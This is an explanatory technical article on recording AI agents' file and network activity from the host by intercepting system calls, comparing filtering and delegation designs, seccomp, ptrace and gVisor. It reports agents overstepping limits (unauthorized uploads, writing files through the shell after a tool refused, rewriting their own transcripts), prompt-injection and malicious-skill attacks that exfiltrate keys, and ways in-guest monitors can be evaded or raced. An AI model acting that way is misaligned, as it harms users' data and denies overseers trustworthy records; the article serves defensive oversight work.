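# Logging an AI agent's file and network access by having the host handle its system calls

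## What is a system call, and why record an AI agent's actions there?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model reads a request, picks an action such as running a command or editing a file, receives the result and picks the next action, until it judges the work finished. AI agents that write software run on developers' own machines and on rented servers, typically with all the permissions of the person who started them. If one of them deletes the wrong directory or sends a file to a stranger, somebody has to work out what happened. One way to prepare is to run the agent in an isolated environment where it can reach files and networks only through requests to trusted software outside, which logs each request. Programs on ordinary operating systems already make such requests, which are called system calls.

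### Processes, the kernel and the guest

A process is a running program together with its own region of memory. It cannot directly access the disk, the network card or another process's memory. Only the kernel, the part of the operating system that runs with full control of the hardware, can do that, so a process must send the kernel a request, called a system call, to use anything beyond its own memory. The process puts the operation's number and arguments in the processor's registers and executes a special instruction. The processor then switches into a privileged mode and jumps to the kernel's code, which checks whether the operation is allowed, performs it if so, and returns a result or an error.

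Linux has more than 300 system calls, but a handful cover most of what an auditor wants to know. `openat` opens a file, `read` and `write` move data, `unlink` deletes a file, `clone` creates a process, `execve` loads a new program into a process, and `connect` opens a network connection. The recorder in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) traces only 15 calls, including these seven. Programs make system calls constantly. A web server, for example, typically needs dozens to hundreds to answer a single request, according to *TraceLib* (2026).

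When a process opens a file, the kernel returns a small number called a file descriptor, and later reads and writes use that number instead of the file's name. Network connections work the same way. The name or address appears once, in the call that creates or connects the descriptor, so recording those calls shows which files and hosts a process had access to without storing every read and write.

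System call interposition means placing software between a program and the kernel so that chosen system calls pass through it. MIT's lecture notes *System call interposition* (2025) give three reasons to monitor a program that is not fully trusted this way: the system call boundary already exists for security, the program must cross it to reach files, the network and other processes, and nobody has to rewrite the program. The boundary also holds when the program is malicious. A check inside a software library would not, because the program shares memory with the library and can overwrite it.

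The software that records an AI agent's system calls should run outside the environment in which the agent works. The guest is this environment and everything the agent starts inside it, and the host is the machine that runs the guest. The guest may be a group of restricted processes, a container (processes that share the host's kernel but have their own view of files and network) or a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own kernel). Isolation means that processes in the guest can reach the host's resources only through channels that the host provides. The host layer is the trusted software at the host's end of those channels. It receives each request from the guest, decides whether to allow it, carries it out or lets it proceed if allowed, and records it.

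### From one tool call to many system calls

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test in a software project. The agent reads some source files, starts a shell to run the test, downloads a missing package, edits a file and pushes the change to a remote repository. This is an ordinary workload. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured 144 runs of the coding agent Claude Code on software engineering tasks with two models. Shell commands took 81% of all tool time with one model and 99% with the other. Running tests took the largest share of shell time (73% with the first model, 45% with the second), and installing packages took about a tenth.

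The model only produces text. A conventional program called the harness surrounds it. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) defines the harness as every part of the system other than the model. When the model writes a tool call (a tool's name and arguments), the harness parses it, starts a process in the guest to carry it out, collects the output and feeds it back to the model.

When an agent downloads a package, for example, the model requests one shell command to install it. The harness calls `clone` and `execve` to start a shell, and the shell does the same to start the installer. The installer opens its library files, looks up the address of the package index through a name server, connects to that address, receives an archive and writes out its contents. If the package comes as source code, the installer may start another process to build it, and that process runs code from the package's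 author that neither the developer nor the model has read.

| Step of the task | What the transcript holds | System calls underneath |
|---|---|---|
| Read source files | One tool call with the path, and the text returned | `openat` and `read` on each file |
| Run the test in a shell | One command and its printed output | `clone` and `execve` for the shell and the test runner; `openat` for each module; whatever the test code does |
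| Download a package | One command and its printed output | `execve` for the installer; `connect` to the name server and the index; `openat` and `write` for each new file |
| Edit a file | One tool call with the new text | `openat` for writing, then `write` |
| Push the change | One command and its printed output | `execve` for git and its helper program; `openat` on the login key; `connect` to the remote host |

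Nobody can derive the right-hand column from the developer's request. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same request leads to a different set of actions on each run. When Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times, the runs took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and ended in three different solutions.

### Why the transcript is weak evidence

The harness normally keeps a transcript of the prompts, the model's outputs, and the tool calls and their results. It is natural to read this transcript after an incident, and it includes information that system calls don't, most importantly the user's request and the model's stated reasons. But it has two defects as evidence of what happened to files and networks.

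One limitation of an AI agent's transcript is that it records the tool call but not what the resulting program does. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack using a "skill", a downloadable folder of instructions and scripts that an agent consults for a kind of task. The attacker adds a line to the instructions telling the agent to refresh a cache by running a script from the folder. The script uploads the user's private login keys to an outside server, then performs the check the user expected. The transcript shows only one shell command with a successful exit code, while the system calls show the program `curl` opening the key file and connecting to the attacker's host. Transcripts omit the details of harmless work too. In one of the paper's runs, the model wrote a few lines of code to look up seven titles in a bibliographic database. The code made 35 connections,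 but the transcript recorded a single action.

The other defect is that only the harness writes the record. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, found this in all 16 of the frameworks for building AI agents that they audited. They then altered one harness to leave out a model reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. A hash chain, which ties each log entry to the one before it so that later changes can be detected, still verified on all 28 runs because the records were already false when they were written. Gaps also occur without tampering. Unmodified SWE-agent saved records that lacked tool calls on 19 of 28 runs, because it refuses some replies and then stores neither the reply nor the refusal. The refused calls never ran, so a log of system calls would not have contained them either. But nothing in the saved files indicated a gap, so a reader can't assume that a transcript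 is complete.

An AI agent may also be able to edit the file. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of the three command-line coding agents tested, Claude Code and Codex CLI, could rewrite their own transcripts when the user had switched off permission checks. An operating system's kernel, by contrast, writes an audit trail that the audited program cannot access.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a short proof of why it matters who writes the log. It compares two possible histories of the same week. In both, the AI agent sent two emails with approval, but in the second it also sent a third without approval and left it out of its log. The two logs are identical, so no rule that uses only the log can establish that every email had approval. Signing the log does not help, because the signature would be valid in both cases. Telling the histories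 apart requires a record written by something outside the audited party's control, such as the mail gateway that every message must pass through. The host layer can write such a record for files and network connections.

The host layer's record has its own limits. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) observe in *AgentSight* that a monitor that sees only system calls can't distinguish an AI agent writing a data analysis script from one writing a malicious payload. Their tool and AgentLoupe therefore also capture the traffic between the harness and the model and try to link it to the system calls.

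### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines three terms that help explain what such records are meant to achieve. Accountability, the goal, means that an auditor can determine whether a system complied with a policy and assign responsibility if it did not. Auditability means that the system produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for the auditor to do this. Auditing is the process of reconstructing the system's behaviour from that evidence and reaching a verdict. The paper argues that no AI agent system can be accountable without being auditable.

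Stated that simply, the thesis follows almost from the definitions. Nian and colleagues give it more content by dividing a verdict into five parts: the action, its context, whether it complied, which component was responsible, and what protects the record from alteration. Each part needs its own evidence. If the log format omits a field that a policy depends on, the verdict is "undecidable" rather than "complied" or "violated", however many events the log contains. In the example task, suppose the developer's company allows packages only from its own index. A log that lists every installation but no network addresses cannot show whether the AI agent followed that rule. The choice of what to record therefore limits which rules anyone can check later. Nian and colleagues offer only an informal argument that the five parts suffice, and they have not completed a full audit on a deployed system.

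The law is moving towards requiring records, but it does not settle this choice. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow events to be recorded automatically. The duty applies from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III, and from August 2028 for the products in Annex I. As Zhao notes, Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given claim, and whether an AI agent counts as high-risk depends on its use.

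### Three assumptions about the AI agent

How good a record has to be depends on what one assumes about the AI agent, and three assumptions recur in what follows.

*The AI agent makes mistakes.* It pursues the user's task but does something the user did not want, with no attempt to hide it. In September 2026 OpenAI began disclosing misaligned actions by its AI agents, and Bühler and colleagues recount one such mistake. An agent had already retrieved the right data locally, but it then uploaded the data to a public paste service without authorization, just to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. A transcript is often enough to reveal a mistake, provided that the mistake happened in a declared tool call and not inside a script.

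*Injected instructions have misled the AI agent.* Text from a web page, a file or a package has steered it towards someone else's goal. Zheng and colleagues staged this with a task close to the running example, telling an AI agent to download and build a project whose README file pointed to a web page with a hidden prompt. The AI agent read the system's list of user accounts and sent it to an outside server, believing this was a build step. Their tool captured 521 events and merged them into 37. Under this assumption, the transcript may be useless even if it is honest, because the AI agent does not know what it has done.

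*The AI agent is hostile and may control the whole guest.* The auditor assumes that the agent, or code it has fetched, can change any file or program in the guest, stop any process there and, in a virtual machine, alter the guest's kernel. Operating systems have long assumed that programs may be hostile, while the software around AI agents mostly treats the model as a cooperative component, according to Li and colleagues. Under this assumption, the auditor can trust only what the host layer recorded, not the transcript or the output of any recorder that runs inside the guest. AgentSpy is one such recorder, which collects system calls within the virtual machine and copies the files out at the end. That suits the threat Bühler and colleagues consider, a malicious skill working through an otherwise benign AI agent, but an attacker who took over the virtual machine's kernel could stop AgentSpy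 from recording.

### Logging and blocking

Logging records that a request took place, while blocking prevents it from taking effect. A log entry about the stolen login key doesn't bring the key back. But logging is still needed when the host can block requests, because allowed actions need a record and blocked ones need an explanation if someone asks next month why the AI agent tried them. Nian and colleagues reply along these lines to the objection that blocking matters more than auditing.

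In practice, one interception point often serves both access control and logging, because they need the same information at the same moment. To decide whether a process may connect to a network host, the host layer must hold the request and know which process made it, the requested operation and its arguments. A useful audit record contains the same information plus the outcome. This is true whether the host layer approves the guest's own call (filtering) or performs the operation on the guest's behalf (delegation).

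Whether the aim is to check an agent's actions or to record them, the point where this happens has to cover every path the agent can take. Coding agents commonly put their checks into individual tools, and Li and colleagues show that this achieves little. Gemini CLI's file tool refuses to write outside the project folder, but in all five runs the model wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had refused. A log kept by the file tool would have missed those writes. At the system-call boundary, the file tool and the shell both use the same calls to open and write a file.

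The two aims can also conflict. If a sandbox blocks the first step of an attack, the later steps never happen, so the auditor does not learn what the attacker was after. For this reason, Bühler and colleagues let malicious skills run to completion inside a disposable virtual machine. That is reasonable when testing a skill before use, but if the virtual machine holds a real login key, most operators would rather block the attack and accept a shorter log.

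## How does the host layer take over a guest's system calls?

The host layer can take over a guest's system call by filtering, where the guest's own call proceeds once approved, or by delegation, where the host layer makes the call instead.

*Ostia*, by Garfinkel, Pfaff and Rosenblum, compares a system that filters calls with one that delegates them. The filtering system is J2, the second version of the Janus sandbox. The delegating system, also called Ostia, was built to avoid J2's problems. Both systems are more than twenty years old, but sandboxes for AI agents still use the same two designs. In both systems, a small piece of code in the kernel stops the calls, and an ordinary process outside the sandbox decides how to handle them. That process is easier to write than kernel code, and a bug in it does less damage.

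### Filtering: the guest's call waits for permission

Suppose the AI agent in the running example starts a test, and the test runner opens the file `settings.ini`. J2 consists of a kernel module, `mod_janus`, and a monitor process. Garfinkel, in *Traps and Pitfalls*, breaks such a call into five steps:

1. The test runner calls `open("settings.ini")`, and the processor enters the kernel.
2. A hook at the kernel's entry point passes control to `mod_janus`, because `open` is on the list of sensitive calls.
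3. `mod_janus` puts the test runner to sleep and notifies the monitor.
4. The monitor wakes up, fetches the details of the call from `mod_janus`, compares them with its policy and answers "allow" or "deny".
5. After "allow", the kernel resumes the test runner's call as normal. After "deny", the call returns an error and the file stays closed.

Once the monitor allows the call, the kernel, not the monitor, opens the file for the test runner, using the test runner's permissions. A log that the monitor keeps therefore contains the request and the decision, but not necessarily the result. J2 stops most calls only on the way into the kernel, so its monitor would not detect that an allowed `open` failed because the file did not exist. J2 stops `fork`, which creates a process, on its way out of the kernel so that the monitor can attach to the new process before it runs any code. Otherwise, neither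 the policy nor the log would cover anything the test runner started.

Step 4 is harder than it looks, because a system call carries little information by itself. According to MIT's lecture notes, the meaning of a file name depends on the caller's current directory, and the meaning of descriptor 5 depends on the caller's descriptor table. A monitor can work these out from earlier calls or query the kernel. Janus originally kept its own table of the connection type for each network descriptor. The table could become wrong because the programmers had overlooked a call that duplicates descriptors, and nobody noticed for several years, although various people read the code. The programmers fixed the problem by querying the kernel directly. An auditor who reconstructs descriptors from a stored log has to track them in the same way as the original Janus, and by then the kernel can no longer supply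 the answer.

File names cause a similar problem. Two processes can have different root directories, so the same path can lead them to different files. In J2, `mod_janus` again relies on the kernel, calling its code to turn each path into a full path as seen by the calling process. A log also needs full paths, because an entry with only `../settings.ini` is hard to match to a file later.

### Delegation: the host layer opens the file

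Under Ostia, the test runner cannot open anything itself. The kernel module refuses every call that would give direct access to files or networks, and the same `open` goes as follows:

1. The test runner calls `open("settings.ini")`. The kernel module sends the call back to a small library that Ostia has loaded into the test runner's memory.
2. The library turns the call into a message and sends it over a local socket to a process outside the sandbox. (Garfinkel and colleagues named this process the "agent", long before the word acquired its present meaning.)
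3. The host-side process checks the request against its policy and, if the policy allows it, opens the file.
4. It sends the open descriptor back over the socket. Unix has a type of local socket that can carry descriptors between processes as well as data.
5. The library returns the descriptor to the test runner, which from then on reads the file directly.

A hostile program could overwrite the library, but that would not let it escape the sandbox, because the library only prepares requests. If a program bypasses the library, the kernel module still refuses the call, and the host-side process checks every message it receives. Garfinkel and colleagues therefore do not count the library's 1,000 lines as trusted code.

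Ostia's kernel module has about 200 lines of C, compared with 1,400 for J2's. Garfinkel and colleagues wrote Ostia's in a few days, while J2's took many weeks. Outside the kernel, the two systems are about the same size, at 3,200 and 3,000 lines. The smaller kernel module matters because a bug in the kernel can expose the whole machine, whereas a bug in the host-side process usually only breaks the sandbox. Line counts are a crude measure of security, as Garfinkel and colleagues concede. Linux's standard tracing interface had fewer than 300 lines at the time, and it still had serious vulnerabilities.

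Ostia's small kernel module leaves more work to the host-side process, which must use the caller's current directory, user identity and default permissions for new files. Ostia therefore also delegates the calls that change these. Each guest process also needs its own host-side process. If two programs shared one, and one program asked to wait for a message from the other, the host-side process would wait too and could never serve the program that was supposed to send the message. Ostia avoids this by creating another host-side process whenever a guest process forks. This also helps with logging, because each request arrives on a connection that belongs to one known process.

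Delegation makes a log entry more informative because the host-side process makes the call itself and can record which file it opened and whether that worked. That file may not be the one the guest requested. In Ostia's design, for example, the host-side process can answer a request for the system's password file with a private copy, so a complete entry would need both the requested name and the name of the file actually opened. The library can also rewrite requests. It can replace a call that shortens a file with one that opens the file and another that shortens it, so the host-side process doesn't have to support the original call. The log would then show an `open` that the program never made.

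One call, `execve`, cannot be delegated to another process because it replaces the program in the process that makes the call. Ostia's kernel module adds a variant, `fexecve`, for this case.

### Which calls have to stop

Since a program names a file only when it opens it, the host layer can control how a process obtains descriptors and then let the process use them freely. Garfinkel and colleagues sorted the calls along these lines:

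| Kind of call | Examples | Who carries it out in Ostia | What the host-side process can log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtains a descriptor for a file or connection | `open`, `socket` | Host-side process, which returns the descriptor | What the guest asked for, and the outcome |
| Acts on a name or address | `rename`, `mkdir`, `sendto` | Host-side process | The name or address, and the outcome |
| Changes the properties of something already open | `bind`, `ioctl` | Host-side process, using a descriptor from the guest | The object and the change |
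| Uses a descriptor | `read`, `write` | Guest | Nothing |
| Copies or closes a descriptor | `dup2`, `close` | Guest | Nothing |

`connect` contains a network address, so it also goes to the host-side process.

The scheme is safe only if a guest process cannot acquire a descriptor any other way. Ostia starts the first process with just its standard input, output and error channels. Every later descriptor comes from the host-side process, either directly or through a parent process. Processes can also pass descriptors to each other in messages, so the policy also covers the calls that send and receive those messages.

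With selective forwarding, a program that opens a large file and reads it in a thousand pieces stops once instead of 1,001 times. The log is also much smaller than it would be if every call were forwarded.

The drawback is that the log shows what a program opened or connected to, but not what it did afterwards. If the test runner opened a login key for reading, the log shows that it opened the file but not whether it read any of it. If `git` connected to a remote host, the log shows the address but not how much data `git` sent. In the malicious-skill attack described earlier, most investigators would draw the right conclusion from such a log, but it would not prove that the key was sent over the connection. The log also doesn't show how long a process kept its access, because `close` runs directly. To find out whether a file changed, an auditor has to compare its contents before and after,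 or have the host layer intercept writes as well.

The host layer can also keep the descriptor and relay the data itself. *Airlock* (2026) describes how Nvidia's OpenShell, a current system that runs and isolates AI agents, does this for network traffic. A small process in the sandbox, called the broker, intercepts every socket call the agent makes and forwards it to a supervisor in a separate container. The supervisor checks the destination, opens the real connection and relays the bytes in both directions. It can therefore count the bytes, which Ostia's host-side process cannot do, but it has to handle every one of them. A separate barrier blocks every network route out of the sandbox except the channel to the supervisor, so a program that bypassed the broker could still send data only to the supervisor.

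For files, OpenShell instead uses Landlock, a Linux facility for restricting a process's file access, to give the kernel a list of permitted paths to enforce. File accesses need not go through the supervisor, so its records are a poor source for file activity, though they are a natural one for network activity.

### When the approved file is not the one that opens

Filtering is flawed because what a call refers to can change between the monitor's check and the kernel's action. This check-to-use race, often abbreviated TOCTOU ("time of check to time of use"), took years to understand fully.

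| Time | Guest process | Monitor | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One thread asks to open the path stored at a certain place in memory | | Pauses the thread |
| 2 | | Reads the path, approves it and logs it | |
| 3 | The path stored at that place changes | | |
| 4 | | | Resumes the call, reads the path and opens the file it now names |

The race is possible because of how a process passes arguments to the kernel. The process passes numbers in the processor's registers, and the kernel copies them immediately. A path or network address is too long for a register, so the process passes a pointer, the memory address where the text begins. The kernel copies the text only when it is about to use it. Until then, the paused thread can't change the text, but other threads of the same process can, and so can any process that shares the memory. This doesn't require an attacker, since a badly written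 program with several threads could change the text by accident.

Other shared state can change besides memory. Threads can share a current directory and a descriptor table, and all processes share the file system, where a name can later refer to a different file. In the general pattern Garfinkel describes, the monitor approves an operation that depends on shared state, the state changes, and the kernel then grants access to something the monitor did not approve.

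As a result, a log entry can correctly record the file name that the monitor read even though the process received a different file. Garfinkel noted that such races can mislead intrusion detection tools as well as sandboxes, and a tool that only observes is in some ways worse off because it cannot refuse a call that is hard to interpret.

*A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) found that 282 of the 407 system calls in Linux 6.14 (69%) take at least one pointer to the caller's memory. That figure overstates the problem for an audit log, since most of the pointers lead to data buffers or options that security tools rarely record. But 96 of the calls take a pointer to a file name or file handle and 8 take one to a network address, and auditors need those fields. A merely careless AI agent should rarely cause the host layer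 and the kernel to read different values, but if the agent is hostile, an auditor can't rely on any name that the host layer read from guest memory before the kernel read it again.

J2 repairs this by having `mod_janus` copy the path or address into kernel memory as soon as it stops a call. The kernel and the monitor both read that copy, so both use the same text. The copying takes about a quarter of the module's code and leaves two gaps. First, it doesn't protect the directories and descriptor tables that threads share, so J2 refuses to run programs with several threads. Today that would rule out a lot of ordinary software. Second, although the text of the path is fixed, the path can still be made to lead to a different file, for instance through a symbolic link, which is a file that redirects to another path. Garfinkel and colleagues knew of no filtering sandbox that had solved this second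 problem.

Delegation removes the race over arguments. The host-side process receives the request as a message, so it has its own copy of the path. It checks the path in that copy and uses it to open the file, with its own current directory and descriptor table. Later changes to the guest's memory don't affect either step, and the log can take the name from the same copy.

The file system is still shared, so a host-side process that checked a name and then carelessly opened it could get the wrong file too. Garfinkel and colleagues state that delegation alone does not prevent this. It does make the problem a familiar one, because a single trusted program now controls both the check and the opening. That program can follow a path one directory at a time and refuse unexpected links, and Linux's `openat2` call now lets it refuse all symbolic links along a path. A filtering monitor can't do the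 same, since it does not control how the guest's program opens its files. For logging, the safest order is probably to open the file first, ask the kernel what the new descriptor refers to, and record that.

A recorder that only observes can also record later, at the fixed points deep inside the kernel where Linux runs its security checks. By then the kernel has copied the arguments, so the file name in the record is much harder to falsify. Houssel and colleagues recommend recording at these points with eBPF, a facility for running small checked programs inside the kernel. However, several system calls can lead to the same check, so the record does not identify which one the program made.

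### Four Linux mechanisms

J2 and Ostia each required a custom kernel module. A host layer today can use mechanisms that come with Linux, and the choice of mechanism determines whether delegation is practical.

| Mechanism | Who wakes up when the guest makes a call | What data is visible | Can the host layer act for the caller? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ptrace | A tracer process | Registers, memory and the result | Partly: it can change the call, skip it or set its result |
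| seccomp filter | Nobody; a small program in the kernel decides | The call's number and raw arguments, but no memory | No |
| Syscall User Dispatch | The calling thread itself | Everything in its own process | No, because no host process takes part |
| seccomp user notification | A supervisor process, for calls that a filter selects | Number, raw arguments and thread; memory through a separate read | Yes, and it can hand over a descriptor |

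**ptrace** is the interface that debuggers use. According to the Linux manual's *ptrace(2)* page, the kernel can stop a traced thread on entry to and exit from each system call. The tracer reads the arguments at the first stop and the return value at the second, so its log can include the call's outcome, which J2's monitor mostly lacked. Two options suit an audit. One makes the tracer automatically follow every new process, and the other makes the kernel kill the traced processes if the tracer exits, so the guest can't continue unrecorded.

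A tracer that only approves calls is a filter and has the same race. A tracer can also stop a call from executing and supply a result, but ptrace has no operation for placing a descriptor in the caller's table, so delegating an `open` is awkward. A thread can have only one tracer, so if the host layer is using ptrace, an AI agent can't attach a debugger to its own crashing program.

**seccomp filters** handle calls without waking another process. The host layer gives the kernel a short program that runs on every call and returns an action, such as allowing the call or making it fail with an error. Child processes inherit the filter, and it stays in place when a process loads a new program. According to the Linux manual's *seccomp(2)* page, the filter receives the call's number, the processor architecture, the address of the instruction that made the call and up to six raw arguments. It cannot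 follow a pointer. The Linux kernel's documentation presents this as protection against check-to-use races, and it is, because a filter that never reads the guest's memory can't be affected by a change in it. The same limit prevents a filter from permitting or refusing an `open` according to the file's path, as *Making 'syscall' a Privilege not a Right* (Yang, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2024) points out.

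The same limitation makes seccomp filters poorly suited to logging. One filter action allows a call and writes an entry to the kernel's audit log, but the filter can supply only a pointer to the file name, not the name itself. The ordinary "allow" action never produces an entry.

**Syscall User Dispatch** is unsuitable for this purpose. Linux developers added it for Wine, which runs Windows programs on Linux and has to catch the Windows system calls those programs make. The kernel turns such a call into a signal to the thread that made it, and a handler in the same process responds to the signal. The program can therefore switch the mechanism off by changing a value in its own memory. The Linux kernel's *Syscall User Dispatch* documentation states that it is not a security mechanism and recommends seccomp for sandboxing. Syscall User Dispatch also switches off whenever a process forks or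 loads a new program, which the shell in the running example does for nearly every command. Yang and colleagues fix some of these weaknesses with a processor feature that restricts access to parts of a process's memory. Their monitor still runs inside the process it monitors, so it is not a host layer in the sense used here.

**seccomp user notification**, available since Linux 5.0, comes closest to Ostia's design. A seccomp filter selects certain calls, and for each one the kernel pauses the calling thread and notifies a supervisor process. The notification contains the data the filter received and the thread's ID, which the supervisor can use to read the path from the caller's memory. The supervisor can then open the file itself and, since Linux 5.9, place the descriptor in the caller's table. The guest doesn't need to run a library like Ostia's.

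The supervisor can also tell the kernel to continue the original call. This is filtering, and it brings back the race, because the kernel reads the arguments again after the supervisor has checked them. The Linux manual's *seccomp_unotify(2)* page therefore warns that the mechanism "must not be used to make security policy decisions". A supervisor should continue a call only if the kernel or some other safeguard would stop a harmful version of it anyway.

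The reason for the warning applies only to calls that continue, though taken literally the warning would rule out most sandboxes for AI agents that use this mechanism. A supervisor avoids the problem if it carries out the operation from its own copy of the arguments and never lets the original call proceed. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), a sandbox for code that AI agents run, does this for network connections. Its supervisor copies the destination address once, checks the copy, and uses that same copy to connect a duplicate of the guest's socket. `execve` is again the exception, since the original call has to continue. To let the host application inspect the arguments of an `execve`, Sandlock first freezes every thread and process that could change them, and if it can't do that, it refuses the call.

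User notification has some quirks that show up in a log:

- If a signal interrupts a waiting call and the kernel restarts it, the supervisor can receive a second notification for the same call. A simple logger would count two attempts.
- The caller can abandon a call while the supervisor is still working on it. The log may then contain an operation that took place although the guest never received its result.
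- If another filter has already refused the call, the supervisor receives no notification, so its log lacks the attempt.
- If the supervisor has exited, the selected calls fail. The guest stops working properly, but it doesn't gain unlogged access.

Sandlock also shows how a design that is good for enforcement can be bad for logging. Wang and Zheng let the kernel decide any call that a fixed rule can settle, and send only the rest to the supervisor. This keeps the sandbox fast, but if a port number is enough to approve a connection, the kernel can approve it without the supervisor, which then can't log it. The host application can register a function to receive events from the supervisor, but these events deliberately omit file paths, because a path read from guest memory could be wrong by the time the kernel uses it. An operator who logged only these events would know that a process had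 made a file call, but not which file it wanted. To record the path reliably, the operator would have to log it where the supervisor handles the file operation itself, which Sandlock does when it redirects the guest's writes to a separate copy of the files.

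## Where can the host layer sit, and what reaches it there?

Sandlock's supervisor can record a path reliably only if the file operation passes through it. Every other host layer can likewise record reliably only what passes through it. In the running example, the test runner reads `settings.ini` in the project folder, and the package installer connects to the package index. Depending on the sandbox, these actions may reach the host layer as system calls, requests to a file server, network traffic or calls to a function that the host supplies.

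A host layer close to the AI agent can usually identify the program behind each request. But it also shares more software with the agent, and an attacker who takes over that software can falsify the log or stop the logging.

### In the agent's own kernel

The simplest sandboxes leave the agent's processes on the host's kernel, with or without a container around them. An administrator can load an eBPF program into that kernel and attach it to the code that handles `openat`. When the test runner opens `settings.ini`, the kernel runs the eBPF program, which copies the process number and the path into a buffer, and a recorder outside the guest empties the buffer. The installer's `connect` is logged the same way, with the index's address in place of the path. AgentSight, the monitor by Zheng, Yu and colleagues, observes system calls this way. All containers on a machine share its kernel, so one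 observer covers them all, and an unprivileged process in a container can't unload it.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex also uses the host's kernel. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that many developers' laptops are one-off environments that take work to reproduce in a container. Codex therefore runs commands in the existing environment and restricts them with the operating system's own facilities. The default profile for a project allows writes inside the project folder, allows reads almost everywhere and turns the network off. Under this profile, the test runner can read `settings.ini`, but the installer's connection fails until the user grants more access. On Linux the kernel itself allows the read and blocks the connection, so an operator who wants a record of them needs a separate monitoring tool.

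In Nvidia's OpenShell, Landlock allows or denies the file access inside the kernel, so only the connection reaches the supervisor, through the broker. Nvidia recommends OpenShell in *Which AI agent sandbox logs every file access and network call* (2026), but the paper describes logging only for network calls. For files, it describes how Landlock blocks forbidden paths and mentions no log of permitted accesses.

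The network record is detailed, though. A sample entry in NVIDIA's documentation gives the program (`/usr/bin/curl`), its process number, the destination `api.github.com` with its port, the verdict and the policy that allowed it. For some kinds of traffic, the supervisor can also look inside the connection and handle each HTTP request separately. According to NVIDIA, it can allow a read through a web service while blocking a write through the same service. Sandlock has a similar feature, and Wang and Zheng note that for HTTPS the guest must trust the sandbox's certificate authority so that a proxy can decrypt the traffic and read the request. Otherwise, the host layer can only control and log the endpoint.

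NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes an earlier design in which OpenShell's supervisor ran inside each sandbox and started the agent as a restricted child process. In the newer design, only the small broker stays with the agent, and the supervisor runs elsewhere, for example in a second container. This makes it harder for the agent to interfere with the supervisor directly, but two containers on one machine still share a kernel.

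Red Hat (2026) explains that Landlock, seccomp and the network proxy all assume the kernel works correctly. If an attacker finds a bug that allows writing to the page cache, where the kernel keeps copies of file contents, file permissions no longer offer protection. OpenShell's own proxy and supervisor depend on the same cache, so an attacker could change the supervisor's program or its log without sending it a request. Red Hat still considers these defences suitable for their main purpose of stopping data and credentials from leaving over the network.

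Sandlock makes the same assumption explicitly. Wang and Zheng trust the host kernel, the supervisor and the agent software that embeds the sandbox, and they exclude kernel vulnerabilities from their threat model. This is often good enough for an AI agent that makes mistakes or follows injected instructions, but it is a poor assumption for one that may search for kernel bugs.

### A second kernel in user space

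gVisor, an open-source sandbox that Google developed, puts another kernel between the program and the host's kernel. This second kernel, the Sentry, is an ordinary process. Its developers wrote it in Go, a language that prevents many of the memory errors common in C. The Sentry implements a large part of the Linux system call interface, including process management, signals and a complete network stack. OpenAI and Anthropic both use gVisor to run untrusted or AI-generated code.

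gVisor's *Platform Guide* gives two supported ways for a program's calls to reach the Sentry. By default, a seccomp filter makes the host kernel send a signal to the thread that made the call, and the signal hands control to gVisor. This looks like Syscall User Dispatch, but a program can't switch off a seccomp filter by changing a value in its own memory. The other way uses the processor's virtualization features through KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, and performs best when gVisor isn't already running inside a virtual machine. gVisor once used ptrace as well, but its developers no longer support that option because switching between processes took too long.

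The test runner's `openat` then goes as follows:

1. The call stops before the host kernel can carry it out, and the Sentry takes over.
2. The Sentry copies the path and looks it up in its own tables of folders and mounts.
3. `settings.ini` is in a folder that the host shares with the sandbox, so the Sentry needs the host's file. A helper process, the Gofer, has already given the Sentry descriptors for the shared folders, and the Sentry opens the file relative to one of them.
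4. The Sentry gives the test runner a descriptor number from its own table. Later reads of the file go to the Sentry too.

This takes delegation much further than Ostia does. The Sentry keeps the descriptor tables, current directories and process list itself, so unlike the original Janus, it doesn't have to reconstruct them from earlier calls. It also acts on its own copy of the path, which removes the race over arguments.

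For the same events, the host kernel handles an `openat` from the Sentry, relative to a descriptor that the Gofer supplied, and nothing in that call identifies the test runner. Some file operations don't correspond to a file on the host. By default, gVisor keeps changes to the sandbox's root file system in its own overlay, so when the installer unpacks 200 library files there, the host kernel doesn't create 200 files with those names.

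The difference is larger for the network. When the installer calls `connect`, the Sentry's own network stack builds the packets that open the connection, and the host kernel only forwards them. An eBPF observer on the host that watches for `connect` would therefore record nothing when the installer reaches the package index, although a firewall on the host could still log the address. To record the program's own system calls, an operator has to collect events inside the Sentry, which has trace points for this.

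Graphics processors are an exception to this pattern. gVisor passes an approved subset of requests to the host's driver instead of emulating the processor, so a bug in that driver can expose the host however well the Sentry is written.

An auditor who relies on the Sentry's events must trust both the Sentry and the host kernel beneath it. gVisor's developers expect that someone may find a bug in the Sentry, so it runs under a strict seccomp filter, and an attacker who controls it still needs another vulnerability to reach the rest of the host. The filter doesn't protect the log, because an attacker who controls the Sentry also controls the events it emits. The auditor can then rely only on the host's coarser record of packets and of the Sentry's own system calls.

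Security also depends on configuration. In July 2026 OpenAI reported a sandbox problem to the gVisor team, which released a fix the following week. The team said an attacker could exploit the problem only in a non-standard configuration that gVisor's documentation discourages.

### A virtual machine

In a virtual machine, the guest has its own kernel, which handles system calls itself, so they don't reach the host. Docker Sandboxes, a product for coding agents, uses microVMs, which are stripped-down virtual machines. The agent has administrator rights inside the microVM and can install packages and run its own containers there. It might therefore control the guest's kernel, and the host layer receives only what that kernel sends out.

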